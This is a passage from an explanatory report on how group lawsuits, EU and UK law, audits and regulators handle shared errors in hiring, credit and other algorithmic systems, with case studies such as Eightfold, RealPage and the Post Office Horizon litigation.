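All landlords could still use RealPage. The terms limit the current information that passes between them through the software, but do not require the models to differ. Two landlords with similar buildings could therefore receive similar recommendations from the same method, including any errors it makes.

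### Claims that need no error

Eightfold AI's software evaluates job applicants for many employers. In January 2026, two applicants sued the company in California, in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*. They argue that a hiring score is a kind of credit report, alleging that Eightfold collected information about them and scored them without the safeguards in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law at issue in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*.

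1. The employer tells the applicant about the report in a separate document and gets written permission.
2. The employer certifies to the reporting company that it has done so.
3. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer gives that person a copy and a summary of their rights.
4. The applicant can dispute mistakes, and the reporting company must investigate.

An applicant who never got a notice does not have to prove that the score was wrong, biased or decisive. The central question is whether Eightfold counts as a consumer reporting agency, broadly a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. The answer depends mostly on Eightfold's own conduct, so it could be the same for applicants to every employer Eightfold serves. Eightfold says it uses data from candidates and its customers and does not scrape social media, which supports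 an argument that it only processes employers' own records.

The Act allows statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, so a class of 10,000 could claim between $1 million and $10 million. In federal court, however, Eightfold could rely on *Ramirez* to argue that applicants whose only complaint is that they did not receive a notice have no standing.

This theory may become more attractive as federal support for disparate impact claims weakens. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcing disparate impact rules contradicts Title VII, the main US law on race and sex discrimination at work. Mills describes *Kistler* as an ongoing test of whether the credit reporting law covers AI scores. If it does, applicants would learn that software had assessed them and could see the report,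 making later claims about errors much easier to bring.

### No comparable case about a foundation model

No prominent US group claim from 2025 or 2026 seems to concern an error traced to a foundation model that several businesses used. The closest suits concern other kinds of harm. In *Ambriz v. Google*, for example, people who phoned companies including Verizon and Hulu allege that Google's call-centre software listened to their calls without consent. A federal judge let the case proceed in February 2025, but the claim is about privacy and does not depend on the software having made an error.

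| System | Deployers | Defendant | Legal theory | What came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | UnitedHealth | UnitedHealth and naviHealth | Broken promise that clinical staff would decide claims | Court ordered records on the tool's purpose, use and oversight, but not its code or data | Contract claims pending, no class certified |
| nH Predict | Humana | Humana | Broken promise, unjust enrichment and fraud | 14 deliveries of documents to the plaintiffs, little of it public | Pending, no class certified |
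| SafeRent score | Many landlords | SafeRent and a property manager | Disparate impact on Black and Hispanic voucher users | No public test of the score's accuracy | About $2.3 million, and no scores for voucher users for five years unless validated |
| RealPage pricing software | Many competing landlords | RealPage and landlords | Agreement that restrained competition | Landlords' non-public data fed the common software | More than $141 million from 26 companies by October 2025, with limits on data sharing |
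| Eightfold hiring scores | Many employers | Eightfold | Missing notice and access rights under credit reporting law | No findings on the scores' accuracy | No reported ruling on whether the law applies |

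## How do group claims work outside the United States?

In the European Union, approved bodies such as consumer organisations can sue on behalf of a group, and each country decides whether people must sign up to be compensated. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but only when it injures people, damages property or destroys data, so they don't help someone who loses a job or a loan. The United Kingdom allows opt-out claims mainly in competition cases, but 555 people who opted in to a claim against the Post Office exposed software faults that people acting alone had failed to prove.

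### Who may sue in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, known as the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to have a procedure through which an approved body can ask a court or public authority to stop an unlawful practice, compensate consumers, or both. A body that wants to sue in other member states must be a non-profit that has worked publicly for consumers for at least a year, and must be independent of companies with a financial interest in the case. For domestic cases, countries set their own criteria and can approve a body for a single case. An individual like Derek Mobley could not start a case under this procedure.

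The claim must concern a breach of an EU law listed in the directive, such as those on product liability, unfair contract terms and consumer credit. The European Commission's *Representative actions directive* also includes data protection among the areas covered. The EU's main laws against discrimination at work are not listed, although countries may extend the procedure to them.

Job applicants face a further obstacle because the EU's Representative Actions Directive protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. Someone applying for a mortgage on their home clearly qualifies, but a court could decide that a job applicant does not.

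An approved body can seek an order to stop a practice without anyone signing up, and it does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. For compensation, each country chooses between opt-in and opt-out, but people who live abroad must always opt in. Germany, France and Italy use opt-in, Portugal and the Netherlands use opt-out for their own residents, and in Belgium the court usually chooses.

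The choice between opt-in and opt-out can decide whether a case is worth bringing. Suppose an error costs a million people €50 each, and proving it costs €2 million. An opt-out claim could recover €50 million. If only 2% of those people opt in, the claim is worth €1 million, half the cost of proving the error. The deadline for joining also matters. People can join a German case until three weeks after the final hearing ends, when they know far more about their chances than applicants did when they had to decide whether to join the Workday case.

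The losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs, but individual consumers do not. Countries must make sure costs don't prevent approved bodies from suing, for example through public funding or lower court fees. They may also allow outside investors to fund a case for a share of the proceeds, provided the investors don't control decisions such as whether to settle and don't compete with the defendant. Germany caps the investors' share at 10%, which may be too little to attract funding for a technically difficult case.

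Two other provisions could help in a dispute over a shared model. Once an approved body has produced the evidence reasonably available to it, a court can order third parties, as well as the defendant, to disclose evidence. A body suing a lender could therefore seek records from the company that developed the lender's model, within the limits of national procedure. A final ruling that a company broke the law can serve as evidence in other member states, but only against the same company for the same practice, so a ruling against a vendor would be more useful than one against one of its customers.

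### The AI Act's postponed duties

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is now point 68 on the directive's list. The European Commission's *Article 110* reproduces the amendment that added it. The amendment has no start date of its own, so it presumably took effect when the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026.

Approved bodies can do little with it so far, because the duties most relevant to shared errors do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include systems used in employment and credit assessment. The dates below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

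| Duties | Apply from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| High-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
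| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

The high-risk rules will require providers to examine their training data for bias, keep automatic logs and allow for human oversight. Until those rules apply, an approved body cannot sue a hiring vendor under the Act for failing to do these things. The July amendment allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as race, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but does not require them to look for it.

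The Act also does not itself create a right to compensation. An approved body could use it to seek an order against a practice, but would probably need another law to claim damages.

### Software as a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for the damage their defective products cause, even if they took reasonable care. Software counts as a product whether installed or used online, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

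The rules on components work well for products that share a foundation model. If a defect in the model makes a vendor's product defective, an injured person can seek full compensation from either the vendor or the developer. The developer can escape liability by proving that the vendor's design or instructions caused the defect, for example through a badly written prompt. Neither company can exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

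Products already on the market remain under the old rules from 1985. However, the European Union states in the directive's explanatory recitals that a product becomes a new one when an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. Developers replace their models so often that most models in use should soon fall under the new rules.

Compensation is available only for certain kinds of damage. A person can recover income lost because of an injury, but not income lost because software rejected their application. The recitals exclude pure economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination, unless another law covers them.

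| Harm | Example of a shared error | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Diagnostic products built on one model miss the same rare disease | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| Property | Heating controls from several makers misread the same signal and burst pipes | Yes, unless the property is used only for work |
| Data | Several assistants delete family photos for the same reason | Yes, unless the data are used for professional purposes |
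| Lost job | One vendor's models reject the same applicant at ten employers | No |
| Lost loan | Several lenders' models undervalue the same kind of income | No |

It is unclear how far the directive covers a chatbot's wrong advice, even when the advice causes injury. The recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, but cover damage that software causes when it runs. A developer could argue that a wrong medical answer is only information. An injured user could reply that the software produced the answer and that people are entitled to expect it to be safe.

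### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in four ways:

- A claimant with a plausible case can get a court order for relevant evidence in the defendant's possession. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the court can require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.
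- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. Claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works.

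The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A patient harmed by diagnostic software might, for example, show that it misses a disease far more often than comparable products do. The company would then have to produce evidence that the software was safe or that something else caused the harm.

The recitals also let a court treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This mainly concerns products such as life-sustaining medical devices, where replacing a faulty unit after it fails would be too late. Copies of one model version are more alike than any two pacemakers, so the same reasoning could spare later claimants from proving the defect again. That reasoning would be harder to apply to vendors that had adapted the model in different ways.

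How soon people can use these rights depends on national governments, because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

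### Lost jobs and loans

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, would have helped some of the people whom product liability leaves out. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered AI providers to supply evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives discrimination in AI recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would have made easier.

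The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it expected no agreement among governments. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return a year later. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the Act's rules on hiring and credit do not apply yet, and it gives rejected applicants no right to damages.

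Data protection law may be more useful to applicants. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. EU law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, so the company producing the score can be responsible even though the lender formally refuses the loan. The same reasoning could apply to hiring vendors, and would avoid the American dispute over whether a vendor is the employer's agent. To get compensation, applicants must still prove that the breach caused them financial loss or distress.

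### The Dutch opt-out procedure

The Netherlands has one of Europe's broadest group procedures. Since 2020, a foundation or association has been able to claim damages for a whole group, and the procedure is not limited to consumers or to the EU's list of laws. A case goes through these steps:

1. The organisation files its claim and enters it in a public register. Other organisations usually have three months to file rival claims over the same events.
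2. The court checks the organisation's governance, its funding and whether it represents enough of the people affected. It also checks that the case has a sufficient connection to the Netherlands.
3. If several organisations qualify, the court appoints one to lead the case.
4. People who live in the Netherlands can opt out. Those living abroad must normally opt in.
5. The two sides try to settle. If they fail, the court decides the case and can set amounts of compensation for different categories of people.

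The last step suits errors that harm people to different degrees. For instance, a court could set one amount for people who paid a higher interest rate because of a faulty score and another for those who got no loan.

Proving that an organisation represents the group can take years. The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, sued Oracle and Salesforce over online tracking on behalf of about 10 million people. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam rejected the case because 75,000 clicks on a support button did not show enough backing. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2024, before any court had decided whether the tracking was unlawful. Lawyers also dispute whether EU data protection law permits opt-out damages claims, since it mentions compensation only where people have authorised an organisation to act for them.

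Dutch organisations can also challenge a system without seeking damages. In 2020 a coalition of civil society groups persuaded a court in The Hague to strike down the legal basis for SyRI, a government system for predicting welfare fraud. The government had refused to reveal the risk model, and the court found the system too opaque to justify its intrusion into private life. The groups did not need to prove that the model had wrongly flagged anyone.

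### The United Kingdom after Lloyd v Google

The UK Supreme Court made opt-out claims over data misuse much harder in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued Google for secretly tracking more than 4 million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012. He used an old procedure that lets one person represent everyone with the "same interest" without their permission. To avoid assessing each user's case individually, he sought the same amount for every user. His lawyers suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion.

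The court unanimously rejected the claim. Under the data protection law then in force, a breach alone did not entitle anyone to compensation. Each user had to show financial loss or distress, and some had used their phones much more than others. The court left open a two-stage process, in which a representative first proves that the company broke the law and individuals then claim their own losses. But the first stage produces no money, so few investors would pay for it.

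*Lloyd* concerned a law that Parliament has since replaced, but the difficulty remains. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected an opt-out claim for misuse of private information on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital trust had passed to Google's DeepMind. The court held that this claim too depended on each person's circumstances.

In the UK, opt-out claims are mainly available in competition law. Since 2015, a specialist tribunal has been able to approve them and award damages to a group as a whole. A British tenant could perhaps bring such a claim against landlords that coordinated rents through shared software, as US renters did over RealPage. Other groups in England and Wales can ask for a group litigation order, which lets a court manage individual claims together when they raise common or related issues. Everyone must still bring their own claim,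 so these orders work best for people who know that a particular system harmed them and who lost enough to make suing worthwhile.

### Bates v Post Office

The sub-postmasters fitted that description. They ran local Post Office branches, mostly as self-employed contractors, and from 1999 had to use Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally made the sub-postmaster repay it. It also obtained about 700 criminal convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

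Helpline staff told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having such problems. Lee Castleton rang the helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls at his branch in Bridlington. When the Post Office sued him for about £25,000, he had no lawyer and could not show what was wrong with the software. He lost in 2007, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

Each fault affected few branches, which made the helpline's answer believable. One fault came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland, where a sub-postmaster recorded a cash transfer of £8,000. The screen did not respond properly, and repeated key presses recorded the transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found 112 similar incidents at 88 branches over five years. There were about 12,000 branches, so a sub-postmaster who asked ten others had roughly a 93% chance of finding nobody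 with the same fault.

Alan Bates, who had lost his Post Office branch in Wales in 2003, helped found a campaign group in 2009. He and others sued the Post Office in 2016 with money from a litigation investor, and the number of claimants grew to 555. The judge, Peter Fraser, divided the case into a series of trials. The first used six claimants to decide what the standard contract meant. In March 2019 he ruled that sub-postmasters were not automatically liable for every shortfall shown by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system.

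The second trial examined Horizon itself. The claimants wanted the known error log, in which Fujitsu's engineers recorded faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office first questioned whether the log existed, then disputed its relevance and said that Fujitsu controlled it. The claimants eventually received thousands of entries, along with records of individual incidents. These documents showed that Fujitsu had known of faults while the Post Office was blaming sub-postmasters. Notes from a 2010 meeting included a warning that telling branches about one fault could affect legal cases then under way.

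Using these records, experts for both sides agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The Post Office also had to abandon its long-standing claim that nobody at Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts remotely. In December 2019 Fraser found that the original Horizon was far from robust and that its bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls.

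The claimants had settled days earlier for £57.75 million. Legal and funding costs took about £46 million, leaving the claimants roughly £20,000 each. Many had lost their homes and businesses. The judgment brought greater benefits than the settlement. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024, and government compensation schemes have since paid more than £1 billion.

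### Horizon and shared AI models

People misjudged by a shared model could be isolated in much the same way, because the vendor or developer may hold complaints, test results and reports from other customers that no single applicant sees. The 555 claimants had the evidence to prove the software faulty, which Castleton lacked when he challenged it on his own.

The burden of proof would also matter. English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and sub-postmasters could not obtain that evidence. Under the EU's new product liability rules, courts presume that a product is defective if the company withholds evidence it has been ordered to disclose. But the rules would not have helped most sub-postmasters, because they do not cover purely financial losses.

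Other parts of the case would be hard to repeat. All the claimants dealt with one deployer, which used one system under similar contracts, so the judge could interpret those contracts once for everyone. Every sub-postmaster also knew they were using Horizon. Applicants to employers that share a model often have neither advantage.

Horizon's bugs were also ordinary programming faults. The software was meant to record a transfer once, and an engineer could trace why it recorded the transfer four times. A hiring model that undervalues an unusual career may be running as its developer designed it. Nobody would log an error, because there is no single correct score to compare the model's score with. Claimants would need statistics on many similar applicants, or access to the model so that an expert could change one detail of an application and compare the scores.

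Such tests depend on someone keeping the exact version of the model, its instructions and the original applications. Horizon stayed in use for decades, but a developer may withdraw a foundation model within a year or two. If the model gives the same application different scores on different runs, an expert would have to run it many times and could show only how likely the original rejection was.

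## Which shared errors do group claims miss?

Group claims tend to miss errors that the people affected cannot see, and they offer no remedy for errors that break no law. In the United States, qualified people whom the same model rejects at every employer may have no claim if the reason is unrelated to race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Regulators, auditors and researchers can look for shared errors without waiting for a lawsuit, but most of them depend on records that vendors and employers control.

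### From error to remedy

Suppose a vendor's model wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants. To be compensated, each must learn that software scored them, notice a pattern, identify the model, get into court, prove a loss and reach a settlement or judgment that covers them. If half of those remaining drop out at each of these six steps, about 156 people receive compensation.

Many applicants never learn that a model scored them. Illinois made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI in certain decisions without notifying employees (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). From October 2027, Connecticut employers must disclose a tool's purpose, trade name and categories of data (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The trade name could be especially useful because applicants could recognise the same product at several employers,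 but it would not tell them which foundation model the product uses.

Most people in the pymetrics records applied only once, so they had no pattern to notice. Kyle Behm, whose story *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* retells, was unusual in learning that all the firms rejecting him used the same algorithm. Late discovery can also defeat a claim, because US applicants usually have only 180 or 300 days to file a discrimination charge with the EEOC. The pymetrics data end in December 2022, and the study appeared in 2026, more than two years after that deadline had passed for even the last applicants. Courts sometimes, but not reliably, extend the deadline for people who could not have known.

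Identifying the model requires records that may no longer exist. Federal rules generally require employers to keep application records for one year. Since October 2025, California has required them to keep records for four years, expressly including data from automated decision systems. A vendor that updates its model monthly could use 12 versions in a year, and a fault may affect only some of them.

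An arbitration clause can keep a claim out of court by sending it to a private arbitrator, and a class waiver makes each person bring their case alone. The Supreme Court upheld class waivers for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) and for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). Some employers put arbitration clauses in their application forms, as Circuit City did in a case the Court decided in 2001, so a clause may bind applicants who are never hired. A vendor that is not a party to the agreement cannot always rely on it, which gives applicants another reason to sue the vendor.

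Thousands of people can respond by filing separate arbitrations at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, with fees of about $9.5 million. Fees like these push a company to settle. But each arbitrator hears one person's case, usually in private, so evidence that many employers rejected the same people may never be collected in one place.

The loss is often too uncertain to prove. According to figures from Workday's witness, employers made about one offer for every 13 applications. If a job was worth $10,000 more to an applicant than their next best option, losing an average chance of getting it cost them about $770. Many courts would award nothing, because the applicant would probably not have got the job anyway. But some US courts have awarded a share of the job's value in proportion to the lost chance.

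Finally, a settlement can end a case before anyone else hears about the error. A judge must approve the settlement of a certified class action, and its terms are normally public. Before certification, a company can settle with the few people who sued and require them to keep quiet. The company may also correct the model, but the other applicants won't learn that the model misjudged them. Documents from discovery often stay confidential even after a public settlement, so a vendor whose product has the same fault may not learn of it either.

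### Rejected everywhere, but not unlawfully

Some people would have no claim even with perfect evidence, because private employers in the United States can generally reject an applicant for any reason that no law forbids, even a bad one.

Suppose a model wrongly rejects 5% of the qualified applicants in every racial, sex and age group because they hesitate in one of its games. The groups' pass rates all fall by the same proportion, so a test for adverse impact does not detect the error. If 20 employers use the model on the same game results, all 20 reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues argue that agencies are badly placed to deal with systemic rejection partly because some of it is not tied to any characteristic they have the power to investigate.

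A few laws do cover individual errors. US disability law restricts tests that screen out "an individual with a disability", so a claimant does not always need statistics about a group. The algorithm that assessed Behm seems to have marked him down for a mental health condition, which could support such a claim. Someone marked down for an unusual but harmless habit would have no claim under this law.

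Other laws protect particular interests, such as the accuracy of a credit report or a promise in an insurance contract. Public bodies also have a general duty to provide due process, which private employers lack. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a class action over Idaho's formula for disabled people's Medicaid budgets, a federal judge ruled that the formula violated due process because it was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits. The class did not have to show that the errors fell more heavily on one race or sex.

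US discrimination law may be getting narrower. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes a June 2026 opinion on disparate impact from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The opinion would treat employment practices as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, with no plausible relation to the job. Even people whom a model rejects for no good reason would still have to show that the practice harmed a protected group, and a group harmed by a slightly useful model would probably lose its claim. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and state laws can still go further.

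### Should arbitrary exclusion be unlawful?

There is a good case for keeping the law as it is. Each employer has only bought a popular product and may not know that the others rejected the same person, so it is unclear which of them should pay. Almost any rejected applicant could call the decision arbitrary, and judges would have to decide who was best for jobs they know little about. Employers might return to human judgement, which leaves fewer records and can be just as arbitrary. Hedden and Raghavan's claim that monoculture does not change the number of jobs also supports this position, although their argument is about morality, not legal liability.

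Creel's reply, as Hedden and Raghavan describe it, rests on contractualism, the moral theory that a system is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. Someone shut out everywhere could reasonably reject a shared algorithm if a feasible alternative with few drawbacks would reduce such exclusion without shifting it to other people. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to randomise some of its screening. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) raises a related concern about bottlenecks, narrow points that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. A shared model can make a bottleneck stricter because every employer screens on the same features.

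These arguments support preventive rules better than they support damages. A regulator could show that a screening system causes unnecessary repeated rejections without deciding who deserved which job. It could then require vendors to test for such rejections, or employers to offer a second review by a person. Creel and Hellman also proposed banning any one company or its algorithm from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. A ban would address dependence on one vendor but not the errors that independently built models share.

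### Is one model easier to check?

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture might make discrimination easier to find and fix, because outcomes depend directly on a single ranking, whereas under polyculture they depend on how the firms' different rankings interact and which firm hires first. Their suggestion draws on *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), which argues that discrimination by algorithms should be easier to prove than discrimination by people, who may hide their motives or not know them. But the paper says this depends on regulating how companies design algorithms, and warns that without safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

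The pymetrics study supports the suggestion for cases where investigators have access. Researchers could run the same people through hundreds of models, which nobody could do with hundreds of recruiters. A correction to a shared model can also reach every employer that uses it. But investigators also need to check individual positions, because pymetrics' own pooled figures had hidden the gaps there.

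When employers share one model, a gap between groups is easier to measure, but errors about individuals can be harder to find. A qualified person whom every employer rejects never gets the chance to show that the model was wrong. The model may still look excellent in every employer's records, because those records cover only the people it let through.

The table shows what an investigator would need to find both kinds of error, and how much of it the pymetrics researchers had.

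| Record | What it helps to establish | In the pymetrics data |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity and version | Whether two employers used the same model, and which one to rerun | Yes, though one model could have several IDs |
| Inputs and score | What the model based its decision on | Yes |
| Employer's settings | Whether the score led to rejection | Partly: researchers used one pass mark, but some employers saw three or five bands |
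| One ID for each applicant | Whether several employers rejected the same person | Yes, in anonymous form |
| Interviews and job offers | Whether the score affected the final decision | No |
| Independent evidence of ability | Whether the rejection was an error | No |
| Demographic data | Whether errors fell on a protected group | Race missing for 60% of applicants and gender for 52% |

Outsiders often cannot tell which products share a component. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues suggested that if a study found that several systems failed the same people unusually often, that result could justify giving auditors access to look for a common cause. But such a study has to link each person's results across several companies, which privacy rules may prevent.

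Missing demographic data can leave even a large study inconclusive. The plaintiffs in the Workday case have no ages in their data, for example. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how far missing data could change a group's selection rate. If *n* members of the group applied, *s* of them passed, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the true rate lies between

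*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all applicants of unknown race belong to the group, but the lower limit assumes they all failed and the upper limit assumes they all passed. Suppose 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black passed, and the rate for the most-selected group was 50%. The ratio would be 0.9, which looks acceptable. With another 50 applicants of unknown race, it could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. These extremes are unlikely, but they show that an acceptable ratio can be unreliable when many people have not reported their race.

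### Why lawsuits are a biased sample

Lawyers who are paid only if they win need clients they can identify, a defendant with money and, ideally, damages that do not depend on each person's loss. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the company had a list of the 8,185 people affected and the law set a range of damages. A case is much less attractive to these lawyers if the defendant is a small vendor that goes bankrupt, or if nobody can list the people the fault harmed.

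Fixed damages also influence what people sue over. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, applicants sued under an Illinois privacy law over the use of their facial data in video interviews. The law allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so a class of 10,000 could claim at least $10 million without showing that the software misjudged anyone. The same people would struggle to recover anything for lost chances worth $770 each.

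Court records therefore contain too many privacy breaches and missing notices, and too few wrong scores, to show how often shared models fail. Counting lawsuits can also overstate the problem, because plaintiffs sometimes sue over software that works properly. The apparent absence of US group claims over a foundation model's errors is weak evidence that such errors are rare. If each error had a 1% chance of leading to a prominent suit, 100 errors would still have a 37% chance of leading to none.

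### Regulators' powers

A regulator can avoid several obstacles that stop private claims. The EEOC can demand documents and bring a case for a group without asking a court to certify a class. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement does not bind the agency. The EEOC could in principle use these powers to obtain a vendor's records on applicants to many employers, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

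The EEOC can pursue only a small number of cases. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, plus at least a dozen court actions to enforce subpoenas. These cover every kind of workplace discrimination, and Littler describes a general decline in suits.

Federal policy has also moved away from the statistical evidence that cases about software usually need. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate impact a lower priority. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring.

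In July 2026 the EEOC also voted to propose ending employers' annual reports on the make-up of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. These reports can help investigators decide which employers to examine, but they don't reveal systemic rejection, because they give totals for current employees and do not track applicants from one employer to another. Market concentration is not a reliable measure of systemic rejection either, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, because one vendor's models may vary while rival vendors' models reject the same people.

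### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring tools for bias every year, to publish a summary and to notify candidates. The audits should reveal problems before anyone sues, but few employers have published them. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

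The low number does not prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the rules to apply, and outsiders can't easily check.

The published audits also reveal little about shared errors. They compare applicants by race and sex but do not have to cover age or disability, and they do not track applicants across employers. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where audits gave the number of applicants with missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest.

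Some audits had almost no connection to real hiring. The law allows test data when there are too few real applicants, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores. Gerchick and colleagues also could not tell whether a change between two years' results came from a new model or different applicants, because they had no version numbers.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that contained identical results, probably from the same analysis. Because the law allows pooled data, a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Identical figures can inadvertently show that two employers use the same product, but they don't show how it treats the people who apply to either one.

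Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 state audit that re-examined 32 companies the city had already reviewed. The city had found one possible violation, and the state's auditors found at least 17. The city relied largely on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its helpline never reached the right department. Applicants also can't complain about a tool unless they know an employer used it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025.

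The city may now increase enforcement. It agreed to most of the state's recommendations, and it can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible department has a new commissioner, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. More enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still measure differences between groups and miss repeated rejection of the same people.

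### Incident reports and access for researchers

Incident reporting works best when something visibly goes wrong, such as a crash or a data leak. A hiring model that undervalues the same people every day produces no such event. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, so they probably miss many errors that never reach a court.

Mandatory reporting does not yet fill this gap. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large AI developers report critical safety incidents, but it concerns catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a faulty hiring score. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but not until December 2027 for hiring and credit systems. Even then, a provider that never tests for repeated errors may have nothing to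 report. It would be more useful to require providers to test for repeated errors and to report them when they reach a set level.

Researchers with access to a vendor's data can study arbitrary errors, because they don't need a legal claim or a protected group. But the pymetrics researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements, and their access ended in December 2025. They also had no power to make anyone change a model or compensate the people it rejected.

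The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by giving approved researchers a legal route to data from online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Since October 2025, these researchers have been able to apply for non-public data. LinkedIn is large enough to be covered, but most vendors of screening software are not platforms of that kind. A similar law for hiring would need a different threshold, such as the number of applications a vendor's models score each year.

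## Why do correlated errors matter for safety?

Correlation leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes it far more likely that many happen at once. Simultaneous failures are often harder to recover from than the same number spread over several years. If one hospital's triage software breaks down, neighbouring hospitals can take its patients, unless their software has the same fault on the same night.

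### The same average, a different worst year

Suppose 100 deployers each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. The table compares unrelated failures with failures from one shared flaw that affects either everyone or no one.

| | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 37% | 99% |
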